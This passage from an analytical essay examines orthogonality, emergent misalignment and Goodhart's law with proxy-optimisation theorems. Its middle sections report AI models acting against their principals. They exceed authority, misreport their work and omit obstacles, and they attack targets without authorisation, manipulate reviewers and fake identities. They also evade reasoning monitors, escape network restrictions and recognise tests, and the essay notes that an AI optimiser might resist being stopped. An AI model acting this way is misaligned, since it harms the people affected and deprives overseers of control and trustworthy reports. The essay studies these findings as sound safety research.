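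Whether this counts against fragility depends on how confident we are that the conclusion is wrong. Carlsmith thinks a great many people, given complete control, would produce a far better future than one full of paperclips. If he is right, some small differences in values are not ruinous even under extreme optimisation. A defender of fragility could instead accept the conclusion, as Soares partly does. He suspects that most people, if copied into software and allowed to multiply, would not make a great future, although some would. Fragility then applies to far more cases, but it becomes hard to say which "human values" an AI is supposed to have, because even a perfect copy of one person's values would be a near miss for everybody else.

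The argument is strongest against the intermediate position that any slight error in an AI's values would be fatal but the differences between people's values are harmless. Anyone who holds this position has to explain why an AI's errors would be worse than those differences. A plausible answer, suggested earlier, is that people mostly weigh the same concepts differently, whereas an AI might have the concepts wrong. But then the fragility claim covers only errors in the concepts, and its defenders would have to show that learned values are likely to contain such errors. They would have to show the same thing to answer Grace's objection.

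Carlsmith also argues that people have never depended on having identical values to live together. They have relied partly on shared norms and partly on the fact that nobody could take control of everything, so they have never had to find out what their neighbours would do with that much power. Much of the fear of an AI with slightly different values comes from assuming that it will become a dictator. He warns against taking too much comfort from this, because AI could upset the balance of power. A world divided among AIs that wanted paperclips, staples and drawing pins would also be little better than one ruled by a paperclip maximiser, so some of the power has to remain with agents that care about people.

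One reader of Carlsmith's essay thought that even this was too gloomy about sharing the world with agents whose values differ from ours. Population growth constantly adds such agents and shrinks each person's share of power, but the reader doubted that anyone would be better off in a world of 800 million people than in one of 8 billion. The reader acknowledged that the comparison assumes the newcomers aren't warlike, join our culture and don't band together against everyone else. Children usually meet these conditions because other people bring them up and they never become vastly more powerful than their neighbours.

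## Evidence from language models on goals and values

Barnett and Yudkowsky disagreed about whether a language model that can describe human values is any closer to acting on them. Experiments on trained models provide evidence on that question and on whether training ties a system's goals to its abilities. They can't refute the weak form of the orthogonality thesis, which is only about what is possible. They are a better test of the likelihood claim, because it concerns the systems people actually build.

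### Narrow training and broad misconduct

A language model first learns to predict enormous amounts of text, and its developers then train it to be a helpful assistant. Other people can often fine-tune it, which means training it a little more on examples of one task. Betley and colleagues reported in 2025 that fine-tuning a model on a narrow kind of bad behaviour, such as writing insecure code, can make it behave badly on unrelated tasks. They called this emergent misalignment.

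*Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) includes a later replication with Llama-3.3-70B, an open model from Meta. The researchers fine-tuned the model on risky financial data, scored its answers for alignment, and ran MASK, which tests whether a model will contradict its own beliefs under pressure to lie. They then tried to repair the damage by "steering", which means adding a fixed pattern to the model's internal activity while it writes. They extracted a pattern corresponding to honesty from the original model and tried two ways of applying it.

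| Version of the model | Misaligned answers | Mean alignment score | Honesty on MASK |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0% | 98.7 | 56.3% |
| Fine-tuned on risky financial data | 40.7% | 45.2 | 46.2% |
| Fine-tuned, first steering method | 24.2% | 60.9 | 79.4% |
| Fine-tuned, second steering method | 20.8% | 60.6 | 74.6% |

Defenders of orthogonality can point out that some extra training on one topic was enough to turn a well-behaved model into one that gave misaligned answers about 40 per cent of the time. But the strong form of the thesis also requires the retrained model to be as capable as the original, and none of these scores measures ability. To test that, researchers would have to give both versions the same problems in mathematics or programming. The misaligned answers also don't establish that the model has a bad goal, which would show in plans it pursued over many steps.

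Critics of orthogonality can point out that the damage spread beyond the training topic. If a model's traits were independent, training on risky finance should have changed what it said about money without affecting its honesty. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) repeated one narrow fine-tuning with different learning schedules to see whether some runs would learn the task equally well but stay better aligned elsewhere. They found no strong example. They also compared how fine-tuning changed the model's internal activity on the training prompts and on unrelated test questions, and the two changes were moderately to highly similar. The model seems to have learned something more general than the task, perhaps to act like a person who doesn't care about doing harm.

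Some test questions also drew much worse answers than others. Zhang and colleagues could partly predict these differences from the activity each question produced in the model before the narrow fine-tuning, and even before its training as an assistant. So the bad behaviour partly follows patterns the model had already learned from human writing. This fits Heylighen's view that language models absorb a whole structure of values along with their knowledge, and it counts against picturing a model as a planner with a replaceable goal. It isn't entirely reassuring, though, because connections that spread good behaviour from one area to another can also spread bad behaviour.

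The steering results suggest that these connections are weak. Both methods made the model considerably more honest than it was originally, but they recovered only about 29 per cent of the lost alignment score and removed between two-fifths and half of the misaligned answers. If a single variable controlled good character, raising honesty above its original level should have fully restored the model's alignment.

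Steering also provides some evidence about whether a model can understand honesty without caring about it. A pattern from the original model still made the fine-tuned model more honest, so the researchers conclude that fine-tuning had not changed the direction that represents honesty inside the model. The fine-tuned model apparently still distinguished honesty from dishonesty in much the same way but was less inclined to be honest. This is a good illustration of Yudkowsky's distinction between understanding and caring. Barnett could reply that the model's remaining concept of honesty was useful, since the researchers used it to undo part of the damage from fine-tuning.

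Even the original model, which had a nearly perfect alignment score, scored only 56.3 per cent for honesty under pressure. This suggests that a model can give good answers without behaving well.

### Preferences that grow more consistent

Emergent misalignment shows that training can change how a model behaves, but it does not show whether the model has stable values. In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) investigated this by testing whether a utility function could describe what models say they prefer. They used 18 open and 5 proprietary models, and wrote 500 short descriptions of possible states of the world, such as "You receive a pet parrot" and "AIs gain the legal right to own property". The method had four steps.

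1. They showed a model two of the descriptions and asked which state of the world it would prefer. It had to answer only "A" or "B".
2. They repeated the question with the order reversed, and combined the answers into a probability that the model prefers one outcome to the other. A model that always said "A" would therefore count as indifferent.
3. They gave each outcome *x* an average utility *μ*(*x*) and a variance *σ*²(*x*), and chose the numbers that best fitted the model's answers.
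4. They checked how well the fitted utilities predicted comparisons they had held back.

The fitted probability that a model prefers *x* to *y* is

Φ( (*μ*(*x*) − *μ*(*y*)) / √(*σ*²(*x*) + *σ*²(*y*)) ),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, which turns a gap in utility into a probability. If two outcomes each have a variance of 1 and their average utilities differ by 1, the model should pick the better one about 76 per cent of the time. If they differ by 2, it should do so about 92 per cent of the time.

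Larger models had more decisive and more consistent preferences. They had fewer cycles, in which a model prefers *x* to *y*, *y* to *z*, and *z* to *x*. If a model chose between each pair at random, a quarter of all triples would form cycles. In the largest models, fewer than 1 per cent did. Cycles also became rarer as scores rose on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam that Mazeika and colleagues used to measure capability.

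This is good evidence that consistency increases with capability, as we would expect from Taylor's argument about the traveller going round in circles. However, consistent preferences can still have almost any content.

The experiment is weaker evidence that models *want* what they rank highly. Most of it concerns stated preferences, which are answers to questions rather than choices a model makes during a task. A model asked which of two cities is larger would also give very few cyclic answers, but this wouldn't show that it wanted cities to be large. A model might also have learned a consistent picture of what a typical person or AI would say, and base its answers on that. Part of the increase in decisiveness could come from larger models being less affected by the order of the options. A convincing test would check whether a model's ranking predicts what it does on a long task when nobody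 has asked about its preferences.

Mazeika and colleagues are confident that the rankings reflect real values. They report cases in which models valued themselves more than human beings, or ranked outcomes against the interests of particular people, even though developers had trained them to behave well. If the rankings do guide behaviour, this is a serious problem for the hope that learning about human values is enough, because these models had surely read many times that human lives matter more than software.

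The researchers also changed the rankings by training a model to match the preferences of a citizen assembly. This reduced the model's political bias, and the change carried over to new scenarios. The result gives some support to the view that what a model values is fairly independent of its ability, since a modest amount of training can alter it, but it also suggests that people can alter it for the better.

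### Whether pursuing a goal creates a morality

According to one recent argument, any system pursuing a goal must develop a kind of moral reasoning, because values and justification appear as soon as there is a goal. A paperclip maximiser, for example, has to rank everything else by how much it helps to make paperclips. It may also have to decide whether a plan that would greatly increase production is justified if it might end production permanently. The argument's proponent calls it a weakening of the orthogonality thesis, but concedes that the final goal can still be completely arbitrary.

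This concession leaves very little of the objection. Ranking means by their usefulness is part of intelligence in Bostrom's narrow sense, and calling it moral reasoning doesn't make the machine care about people. The rankings in *Utility Engineering* are values in the same thin sense, since they would be just as orderly if they put human welfare last.

The same argument is stronger on short-term rewards. A drug addict may be clever enough to see that becoming rich first could get them more drugs in the long run, but still be unable to wait. Similarly, an AI that needs steady progress on paperclips might never spend a thousand years on physics, even if it could calculate that this would produce the most paperclips. To reach its goal, it might need other drives, such as curiosity, and these could eventually pull it away from paperclips altogether.

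Yudkowsky's reply to the worry about curiosity was that a clever agent would do the research anyway, as a means to its goals. That holds for an agent that acts on its best plan, but trained systems don't always do so. For example, a program learning to play the game Minecraft usually fails if it is rewarded only for finishing the game, because it almost never gets that far and so has nothing to learn from. Programs do better if their designers reward them for exploring and collecting resources, even though those aren't what the designers ultimately want.

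Some goals are therefore easier than others to instil by this kind of training, which is evidence against the strong form for systems trained this way. A different design might still be able to take any goal, so the weak form is unaffected. Exploring and collecting resources are close to the means that Bostrom expects almost any agent to pursue. If training favours systems that value these things for their own sake, that does not reduce the concern about machines that seek resources.

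The argument ends with a proposal to make AI safer by giving it many goals, which assumes without good reason that each extra goal would double the work of finding the best plan. If it did, a machine with 1,000 goals would need about 10^301 operations. All the computers on Earth now perform about 10^28 a year, so the machine would never finish deliberating about anything drastic. But a program can score a plan against 1,000 goals by adding up 1,000 numbers, and it doesn't need the best possible plan to do something drastic.

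### Alignment from one model to the next

If intelligence tended to produce good goals, each generation of models should behave better than the last without special effort from its developers. We might expect models to behave worse as they became more capable if training made bad goals likely. OpenAI's recent models are a rough test of both predictions, but the evidence is mixed and comes from only a few releases.

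GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026, was more capable than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. According to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), it was also better aligned. OpenAI ran both models on more than 54,000 simulated tasks taken from its own programming work, and Astra received about half as many flags as Sol for the more serious kinds of misaligned behaviour. Astra was better at respecting security restrictions and staying within the scope of its instructions.

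The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, got very different results in a simulated cybersecurity exercise. According to The Blaze's *OpenAI cancels its latest chatbot* (2026), Astra developed and tested an unauthorised attack in 38.8 per cent of runs, more than four times as often as Sol. Astra was also more than six times as likely to try to influence a human reviewer, and almost three times as likely to create a fake identity. An older model, GPT-5.5, did these things at a rate close to zero, though the institute tested it fewer times. When the researchers told Astra to concentrate on specific targets, it still occasionally attacked others.

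These findings are compatible, because a model can behave well in routine work and still behave badly in other situations. OpenAI's tasks resembled everyday programming, which seldom gives a model any reason to attack anyone, whereas the institute's simulation gave the model many opportunities to do so.

The institute's figures also mix willingness with ability. Suppose two models each start an attack in 40 per cent of runs, but one completes a quarter of its attacks and the other completes three-quarters. They are equally willing, but they complete attacks in 10 and 30 per cent of runs. A difference in ability probably explains part of the rise from GPT-5.5 to Astra. It is less likely to explain the fake identities, because inventing one takes little skill, though it could if the weaker models rarely got far enough to need one.

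Similar caution applies to OpenAI's figures, because the company says Astra is better than Sol at controlling its chain of thought (the reasoning a model writes out before it answers) and less likely to put anything incriminating in it. If the flags relied partly on that reasoning, some of the improvement may be due to Astra being harder to catch. OpenAI adds that most of its evidence of evasion comes from tests in which it told the model to evade monitoring.

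### The shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI had planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October 2026, but in late September it announced that the model had failed to meet its standards for safety and alignment. Rai (2026) reports in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* that the model was more deceptive than its predecessor, and that in some tests it didn't accurately report what it had done. It also went beyond what users had authorised without checking with them. Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* adds that it sometimes used external tools when this was unsafe.

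According to Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch*, the model had at the same time become better at complex tasks and less prone to "model laziness", OpenAI's term for stopping before a job is finished. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, described a trade-off between keeping an agent within its limits and letting it push through obstacles.

That trade-off suggests how training could tie capability to bad conduct. An agent that can't open a file might be facing a technical fault, which it should try to fix, or a deliberate restriction, which it should respect. If training rewards finishing the job without clearly distinguishing the two, the agent will learn to work around both. OpenAI hadn't established that this was the cause, and said it would investigate. But if it was, the extra capability and the overreach came partly from the same learned tendency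 to work around obstacles. This would count against the idea that a model's goals and abilities vary independently, and equally against the hope that more capable models will behave better.

Models also overreach outside test scenarios. On 20 September, a different OpenAI model, which was still in training and supposed to work offline, found a gap in the network restrictions and contacted a public chatbot. Mint reports that the company's monitoring system raised an alarm after 15 minutes and that OpenAI stopped the training run about two and a half hours later.

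OpenAI released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, on 17 November. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) describes it as the company's most capable model for complex professional work. In its safety report, which the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz quotes at length in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, OpenAI found that the model did about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests but was more likely to omit known obstacles when reporting on its work. In some tests, it was also better at evading monitoring of its reasoning.

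Mowshowitz argues that similar scores are a step backwards, because he expects the problem to get harder and the tests to get less reliable as models improve. In a later review, *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, Mowshowitz (2026) says that the new model solves extremely hard problems but has great trouble working out what its user wanted, a difficulty he had thought developers were past. His impression agrees with most of the user feedback he had seen, but it is an informal judgement. If it is right, it complicates Barnett's case, which relied partly on GPT-4 usually doing what people meant, because a model can apparently become much more intelligent than GPT-4 without getting reliably better at this.

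The shelved model also shows how a comparison of released models could mislead. A researcher who plotted alignment against capability using only public releases would see similar scores for GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra and miss the worse model between them. When companies withhold their worst-behaved models, the released ones give too favorable a picture of what training produces. This is partly good news, because the likelihood claim matters most for systems that people use, and here the developer noticed a problem and held the model back. How reassuring this is depends on how reliable the tests are.

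### Results that would bear on the likelihood claim

Models may recognise such tests, which is a growing problem. Apollo Research, which evaluates models for deception, looked for cases where a model said it thought it was in an alignment test. According to Forkast, this happened in 43 per cent of samples from a version of GPT-5.5 and 16 per cent of samples from GPT-5.6 Sol. Sol may have suspected a test less often or mentioned its suspicions less often, and the figures alone don't distinguish between the two. OpenAI found more signs of such awareness in GPT-6.2 Astra than in GPT-6 Astra. Mowshowitz thinks GPT-6 Astra was already highly aware of being tested, even when it didn't mention it.

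When a model can tell that it is being tested, its good behaviour is weak evidence against the likelihood claim, because a scheming model would also behave well. Bad behaviour is more informative, though a model might also misbehave because it treats an obvious simulation as a game in which nobody can get hurt.

Better evidence for the claim would come from tests that models can't distinguish from ordinary work. The claim would look considerably more likely if models behaved worse in those tests as they became more capable, even though developers put at least as much effort into improving their behavior. Experiments on emergent misalignment would also support it more strongly if the harmful examples were accidental. Researchers have so far chosen bad data on purpose, so the experiments show that training can make a model behave badly, but not how often it does. If the small number of careless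 or dishonest examples in an ordinary training set had the same effect, developers could produce badly behaved models without meaning to.

The claim would be less plausible if a little training in good conduct spread as widely as training in bad conduct does, and lasted through the later training that makes models more capable. The citizen assembly experiment provides a little evidence of this kind. It would be stronger evidence if the new preferences also governed what the model did on long tasks and survived deliberate attempts to train them away.

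The misbehavior seen in experiments so far fits "bad" better than "alien". Llama gave harmful answers after training on risky finance, and GPT-6.1 Astra exceeded its authority and gave misleading accounts of its work, as an ambitious and slightly dishonest employee might. Neither case resembles the pursuit of an alien goal such as filling the universe with paperclips, and the findings of Zhang and colleagues suggest that human writing shapes even how models go wrong. Someone who expects truly alien goals therefore has to argue that future systems will differ in kind from these, for example because their training will rely much more on rewarding results and much less on imitating people.

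## When pursuing a proxy makes things worse

When Yudkowsky described Goodhart's Curse, he said that nobody had convincingly stated the exact conditions under which it occurs. Researchers have since proved theorems that establish some of these conditions. Some theorems cover proxies that leave out something people value, and others cover proxies that measure the right thing with some error. In both cases, small changes in the assumptions can determine whether strong optimisation helps, stops helping or does harm.

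### Proxies that omit a feature

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, describe the world as a list of features that people care about. They make four assumptions:

- True value rises whenever any feature rises and the others stay the same.
- Resources are limited. Raising any feature uses some of them, and lowering it frees some.
- Each feature has a floor below which it can't fall.
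- The proxy rises with every feature it includes, but it leaves out at least one.

An AI then changes the world gradually until the proxy is as high as it can go. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that if the world settles into a final state, every feature the proxy omits will be at its minimum. If an omitted feature were still above its minimum, the AI could lower it slightly without affecting the proxy and use the freed resources to increase a feature that the proxy includes. That would raise the proxy, so the proxy can't have been at its maximum.

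Their example is a website that recommends content. Its designers care about advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, the diversity of content and the well-being of the community. Each is measured by a number, and true value is the sum of the four. Their squares can't add up to more than 100, and none can fall below 0. Suppose revenue and engagement start at 1 and diversity and well-being start at 7, so the starting state is worth 16. Diversity and well-being are hard to measure, so the program maximises the sum of revenue and engagement. If it raises those two equally and lowers the other two equally, it will pass through a state where all four are 5, which is worth 20, the highest possible value. It will then continue until revenue and engagement are each about 7.1 and the others are 0. That state is worth about 14.1, less than the starting state.

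The theorem depends on the assumption about resources. A factory that maximises output and places no value on its workers' health may still protect their health, but only as long as it needs the workers, because sick workers produce less. The theorem doesn't cover this case, since lowering health wouldn't free any resources for output.

### Neth's example

The theorem shows that omitted features end up at their floors, but not that the result is worse than doing nothing. The philosopher Sven Neth, in *Against Proxy Optimization*, shows the difference with an example that has only two features, such as happiness (*x*) and beauty (*y*). True value is *x* + *y*, neither feature can fall below 0, and resources limit the two so that

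2^*x* + 2^*y* ≤ 20.

The best state that the available resources allow has *x* and *y* both at about 3.32, for a true value of about 6.64. Suppose beauty is hard to measure, so the proxy is *x* alone. Maximising it sends *y* to 0 and *x* to about 4.25, so true value ends at about 4.25. That is a fall from 6 if the world started at (3, 3), but a rise from 4 if it started at (2, 2), because that starting point left most of the resources unused.

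Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell tried to identify when optimisation will do harm, using a condition called compactness. It concerns the set of states that reach a given level of true value within the resource limit, ignoring the features' floors. For every level, this set must be bounded, so that going far enough in any direction leads to a state that either exceeds the resource limit or falls below that level. If compactness holds, maximising any proxy that omits a feature will eventually push true value below any given level, provided that the floor of an omitted feature is low enough.

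Neth's example satisfies compactness. If the floor for beauty were −5 instead of 0, maximising happiness would raise *x* only from 4.25 to 4.32 while *y* fell by 5, leaving a true value of about −0.7. With a floor of −100, true value would be about −96. The AI would keep making this trade because it gives *y* no weight, so even a tiny gain in *x* justifies any loss of *y*.

Neth objects that the condition is too weak, because it covers only what happens if the floors are low enough, and they might not be. Compactness holds in his example wherever the world starts, yet someone starting from (2, 2) gains from maximising the proxy. He also objects that the condition is too strong, because it excludes every measure of true value that has a lower limit. Proxies can surely do harm even if there is a limit to how bad things can get. Suppose we squeeze *x* + *y* into the range from 0 to 1 without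 changing which states are better than which. The move from (3, 3) still makes things worse, but compactness now fails, because every state is at least as good as the lower limit and the feasible states extend without end towards lower values of *x* and *y*.

### Minimal Balance and Actual Balance

Neth replaces compactness with two simpler conditions. Minimal Balance requires that in every feasible state that maximises true value, at least one feature omitted from the proxy is above its minimum. When this holds, maximising the proxy can't produce the best outcome, though it may still improve on the starting point, as it does from (2, 2).

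Actual Balance is a stronger condition. It requires that some omitted feature is above its floor now, and that every feasible state with that feature at its floor is worse than the present one. If it holds, maximising the proxy will eventually leave people worse off than if the AI had done nothing. In the example, the best state without any beauty is worth 4.25, so Actual Balance holds at every starting point worth more than 4.25, including (3, 3), but fails at (2, 2).

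These conditions describe the harm more accurately than compactness does, but Actual Balance comes close to assuming the conclusion. Under the theorem, the omitted feature will reach its floor, and Actual Balance is the assumption that any such state is worse than today's. The argument therefore depends on whether Actual Balance is true of the things people leave out. It probably is for anything that works like a factor in a product, as consciousness seems to, but it may not be for an item in a sum, because large enough gains elsewhere can make up for losing it.

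Neth also says that pursuing true value instead of a proxy is worthwhile if it sacrifices no more value than people would lose by maximising the proxy. In the example of happiness and beauty, that loss is about 2.4. The comparison is easy in a model, but in practice the size of the loss depends on the feature that nobody has measured.

### Wrong weights and misplaced rewards

The theorem doesn't apply to a proxy that includes every feature but gives some of them the wrong weight. Suppose the proxy in Neth's example counts happiness twice, making it 2*x* + *y*. Maximising it gives *x* ≈ 3.74 and *y* ≈ 2.74, for a true value of 6.47. This is less than 3 per cent below the best possible, whereas leaving out beauty loses 36 per cent. The comparison supports the suggestion that an AI might do little damage if it had the right concepts but weighed them slightly wrongly.

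A small mistake of another kind can do much more harm. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) proves that a proxy can lead to severe misalignment if it gives even a little reward for something that is useful only as a means. Suppose an agent gets a reward of 100 each time it reaches its real goal, then needs about 1,000 steps to get back into position. Its average reward is about 0.1 per step. If the proxy also gives 5 per step for waiting at an intermediate stage, where the true reward is zero, the agent will do best on the proxy by waiting there forever. The proxy is wrong only about that stage, and the mistaken reward is only a twentieth of the main one, but the agent can collect it at every step.

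### Normal errors

In theorems about random error, the proxy is *U* = *V* + error, where *V* is true value. Suppose *V* and the error are independent and normally distributed, with mean zero and variances *a* and *b* respectively. We can work out the average true value of an option with a proxy score of *u* as follows.

1. If the option's true value is *v*, its error must be *u* − *v*.
2. The probability of this combination is proportional to exp(−*v*²/2*a*) × exp(−(*u* − *v*)²/2*b*).
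3. This is highest when *v*/*a* = (*u* − *v*)/*b*, which gives *v* = *u* × *a*/(*a* + *b*).
4. The possible values of *v* are themselves normally distributed around this point, so it is the average as well as the most likely value.

If the two variances are equal, an option that scores 10 is worth 5 on average, and one that scores 100 is worth 50. The proxy overstates true value by a growing amount, as Goodhart's Curse predicts, but true value keeps rising without limit. The Bayesian remedy for the optimizer's curse uses the same fraction, *a*/(*a* + *b*), to correct a noisy estimate.

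Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, extend this result to errors that depend on true value. If *c* is the covariance between the two, the average true value of options that score above a high threshold *m* is about

*m* × (*a* + *c*)/(*a* + *b* + 2*c*).

With *a* = 1 and *b* = 0.5, the fraction is 0.67 when *c* = 0, 0.6 when *c* = 0.5, and 1 when *c* = −0.5. A negative covariance helps because better options then tend to have lower errors, so one that still scores highly must be very good. Majka and El-Mhamdi assume that true value varies more than the error does, which guarantees a positive fraction. Without that assumption the fraction can be negative, but only if the proxy and true value were already negatively correlated. With normal distributions, therefore, a proxy that is useful under weak selection stays useful under strong selection.

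### Heavy tails

The tail of a distribution describes how quickly extreme values become rare. In a light-tailed distribution, they become rare very quickly. For example, a standard normal variable exceeds 5 about once in 3.5 million times, and it exceeds 10 about 40 million billion times less often than it exceeds 5. In a heavy-tailed distribution, the probability eventually falls more slowly than any exponential curve. If the chance of exceeding *x* is 1/*x*³, for example, values above 10 are only eight times rarer than values above 5.

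Heights have light tails, so two people with a combined height of 4 metres are probably each about 2 metres tall. Wealth has a heavy tail, so if two people have a combined fortune of a billion pounds, one of them probably has nearly all of it. Likewise, if the error in a proxy has a much heavier tail than the true value, a very high proxy score is probably almost all error.

*On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) proves results of this type for a true value spread evenly between 0 and 1. The same pattern appears in a simpler case, where half of all options are good, with a true value of 1, and half are bad, with a true value of 0. The error is independent of true value, and we keep only options that score above a threshold. The table gives the percentage of kept options that are good.

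| Threshold | Normal error (standard deviation 1) | Exponential error (chance of exceeding *x* is *e*^−*x*) | Power-law error (chance of exceeding *x* is 1/*x*³) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 87% | 73% | 89% |
| 5 | 99% | 73% | 66% |
| 10 | over 99.9% | 73% | 58% |
| 100 | almost 100% | 73% | 51% |

With normal error, stricter selection keeps improving the result. With exponential error, it soon stops helping, because a good option is always *e* times as likely to pass as a bad one. With power-law error, stricter selection eventually lowers the percentage of good options among those that pass, back towards the 50 per cent we would get by choosing at random.

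This happens because the average power-law error above a high threshold is proportional to that threshold. At a threshold of 10, a bad option needs an error above 10 to pass, and such errors average 15. A good option needs an error above 9, and those average 13.5, for an average score of 14.5. The bad options that pass therefore score higher on average than the good ones, so raising the threshold removes a larger share of the good options.

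Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, proved a similar result for true values with no upper limit. If the error is independent and its tail is sufficiently heavier than that of true value, the average true value of the selected options returns to the average for all options as the selection threshold rises. If the error's tail is lighter than any exponential, the average true value of the selected options instead rises without limit. El-Mhamdi and Hoang add that a proxy remains excellent if true value and the error both follow power laws and true value has the heavier tail, because the highest scores then mostly come from options with very high true value.

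El-Mhamdi and Hoang also give a rule of thumb for cases where the proxy's errors follow a power law and true value is limited. If the proxy and true value have a correlation of 0.9, selecting more strictly than about the top half of options can be counterproductive. With a correlation of 0.99, the limit is the top 14 per cent, and selecting the top 1 per cent safely requires a correlation of 0.99995. The rule would be far too cautious if the errors were normally distributed.

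### Errors that are worst for the worst options

When a heavy-tailed error is independent of true value, extreme selection wastes effort but doesn't make the average outcome worse than no selection. In the theorems, a worse outcome requires the error to depend on the option. El-Mhamdi and Hoang construct a case where the error averages zero and has the same variance at every level of true value, but its tail is slightly heavier for worse options. As selection becomes stricter, the average true value of the selected options falls without limit, because they increasingly come from the worst options, where the tail is heaviest. Yudkowsky's example of five good options with precise estimates and five bad ones with very noisy estimates works in much the same way.

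Majka and El-Mhamdi give another example, in which true value can't fall below zero and large errors mostly occur when true value is small. Strict selection then drives the true value of the selected options towards zero and, surprisingly, does so faster when the error has a lighter tail. At a threshold of 100, the selected options are worth about 1/10,000 on average in one version of the example and about 1/1,000,000 in a version with a lighter tail. A very large error is stronger evidence of a bad option in the lighter-tailed version, so knowing which tail is heavier isn't enough to predict how much harm selection will do.

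Even if all of a proxy's errors have light tails, the proxy can fail when the errors depend on true value. Kwa and colleagues imagine a proxy that is exact for very good and very bad options but noisy for those with true values between −1 and 1. The errors average zero at any true value, but the highest scores come almost entirely from mediocre options with large positive errors, so selecting for higher scores never raises true value beyond about 1. (Kwa and colleagues give the limit as 0, but it should be 1, because the better of the mediocre options are more likely to score highly.) If the errors were independent of true value, selecting for higher scores would raise true value without limit.

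These examples show that disaster is mathematically possible, but researchers designed them to produce it. They are relevant to AI if a proxy's errors tend to be largest for the worst outcomes. That could happen if people designed the proxy with ordinary situations in mind and a powerful AI could create situations that were strange and terrible.

### Why almost every proxy can be hacked

A proxy reward is hackable if some change in an AI's behaviour would raise the proxy while lowering the true reward. *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (Karwowski, Bai and colleagues, 2023) cites a 2022 result by Skalse and colleagues that no non-trivial proxy is guaranteed to be unhackable, whatever the environment and the true reward. A trivial proxy, such as one that gives everything the same score, is unhackable only because no change in behaviour can raise it.

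Geometry helps to explain why. Karwowski and colleagues represent each policy, or rule for choosing actions, as a point in a space, and each reward function as a direction in which that reward increases. Similarly, a walker might want to go north but measure her progress in a direction 10 degrees east of north. If she takes a step 5 degrees south of due east, she makes slight progress by her measure but moves slightly south. A step like this exists unless the two directions are the same.

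However, a walker who followed her measure would head 10 degrees east of north and still make more than 98 per cent of the northward progress she could have made. The impossibility result therefore means we can't guarantee that harmful changes will never look like improvements, but it doesn't show that an optimiser would choose such changes.

Pursuing a proxy can make things worse when the walker meets a wall, which represents a limit on what any policy can do. Suppose that her measure points 60 degrees east of north and she comes to a wall running from north-west to south-east. To keep making progress by her measure, she has to follow the wall south-east, which takes her away from her real goal. If her measure had pointed only 30 degrees east of north, she would have followed the wall north-west and kept moving towards that goal. This is how Karwowski and colleagues explain why true reward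 often rises at first and then falls, and why the fall is less likely when the proxy is closer to the true reward. True reward fell in this way in 19.3 per cent of their experiments with simple simulated environments.

### Stopping early

We can use the same picture to work out when to stop. Suppose we know that the proxy and the true reward differ by an angle of at most *θ*. Karwowski and colleagues proved that an optimiser can avoid any fall in true reward by stopping as soon as the proxy's rate of improvement drops below sin *θ* times its greatest possible rate. For the walker whose measure is 60 degrees out, that threshold is sin 60°, or about 87 per cent of the maximum. She should stop at the wall, because her rate of progress by that measure drops to about 26 per cent there.

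The rule is cautious because it protects against every true reward within the angle, including the worst. The walker whose measure is off by only 30 degrees also has to stop at the wall, because sin 30° is 0.5, even though she would have gained by going on. In the experiments, early stopping always prevented a fall in the true reward, but it lost an average of 10 to 44 per cent of the reward, depending on the environment. The guarantee also holds only if the limit on the angle is correct. If the proxy is further from the true reward than its designers think, stopping early may do no better than ordinary optimisation.

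Neth discusses a less demanding version, in which people optimise a proxy until they notice that things are getting worse, then stop and look for a better one. They have to be able to tell whether true value is rising or falling, though they needn't measure it. This is difficult if the damage takes years to appear, or if something else, such as a natural disaster, is making things worse at the same time. If an AI is doing the optimising, it also has to let people stop it, and instrumental convergence gives it a reason to resist.

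### Optimising less strongly

*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) mentions several works that propose limiting optimisation power to reduce the harm from badly specified objectives. One simple method is to choose at random from the options that score above a modest threshold. In the earlier example with power-law errors, a threshold of 2 keeps the top 56 per cent of options, and 89 per cent of those are good. A threshold of 10 keeps the top 0.12 per cent, and 58 per cent of those are good.

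Choosing at random from a large group also limits the risk of disaster. If an AI chooses at random from the top 1 per cent of the options it might ordinarily consider, no option becomes more than 100 times as likely as before. So if one ordinary option in a million is disastrous, the chance of disaster is at most one in 10,000. This works only if ordinary options are mostly safe and people are willing to accept less than the highest score.

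Developers of language models already use a related method. They train a model to get high scores from a reward model, a program that imitates human ratings, and penalise it for moving too far from its starting behaviour. They usually measure how far it has moved with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which compares the probabilities of different outputs before and after training. Kwa and colleagues proved that this penalty can fail completely if the reward has a heavy tail, because a policy could behave normally almost all the time and very occasionally produce something with an enormous score.

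Suppose the chance of a reward above *x* under the starting policy is 1/*x*³. A new policy could produce rewards above a million once in every 100,000 attempts and otherwise behave as before. Its average reward would be about 15 higher, and its KL divergence from the starting policy would be about 0.0003. If rewards were normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, the same divergence could raise the average by only about 0.02. Training might never find such a policy, but the KL penalty would barely discourage it.

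Designers can prevent this failure by putting an upper limit on the reward. But Kwa and colleagues point out that a limit can create a new error when the true stakes have heavy tails. For example, a share-trading program penalized equally for moderate and huge losses would have no incentive to keep a moderate loss from becoming a huge one.

### Changing the proxy

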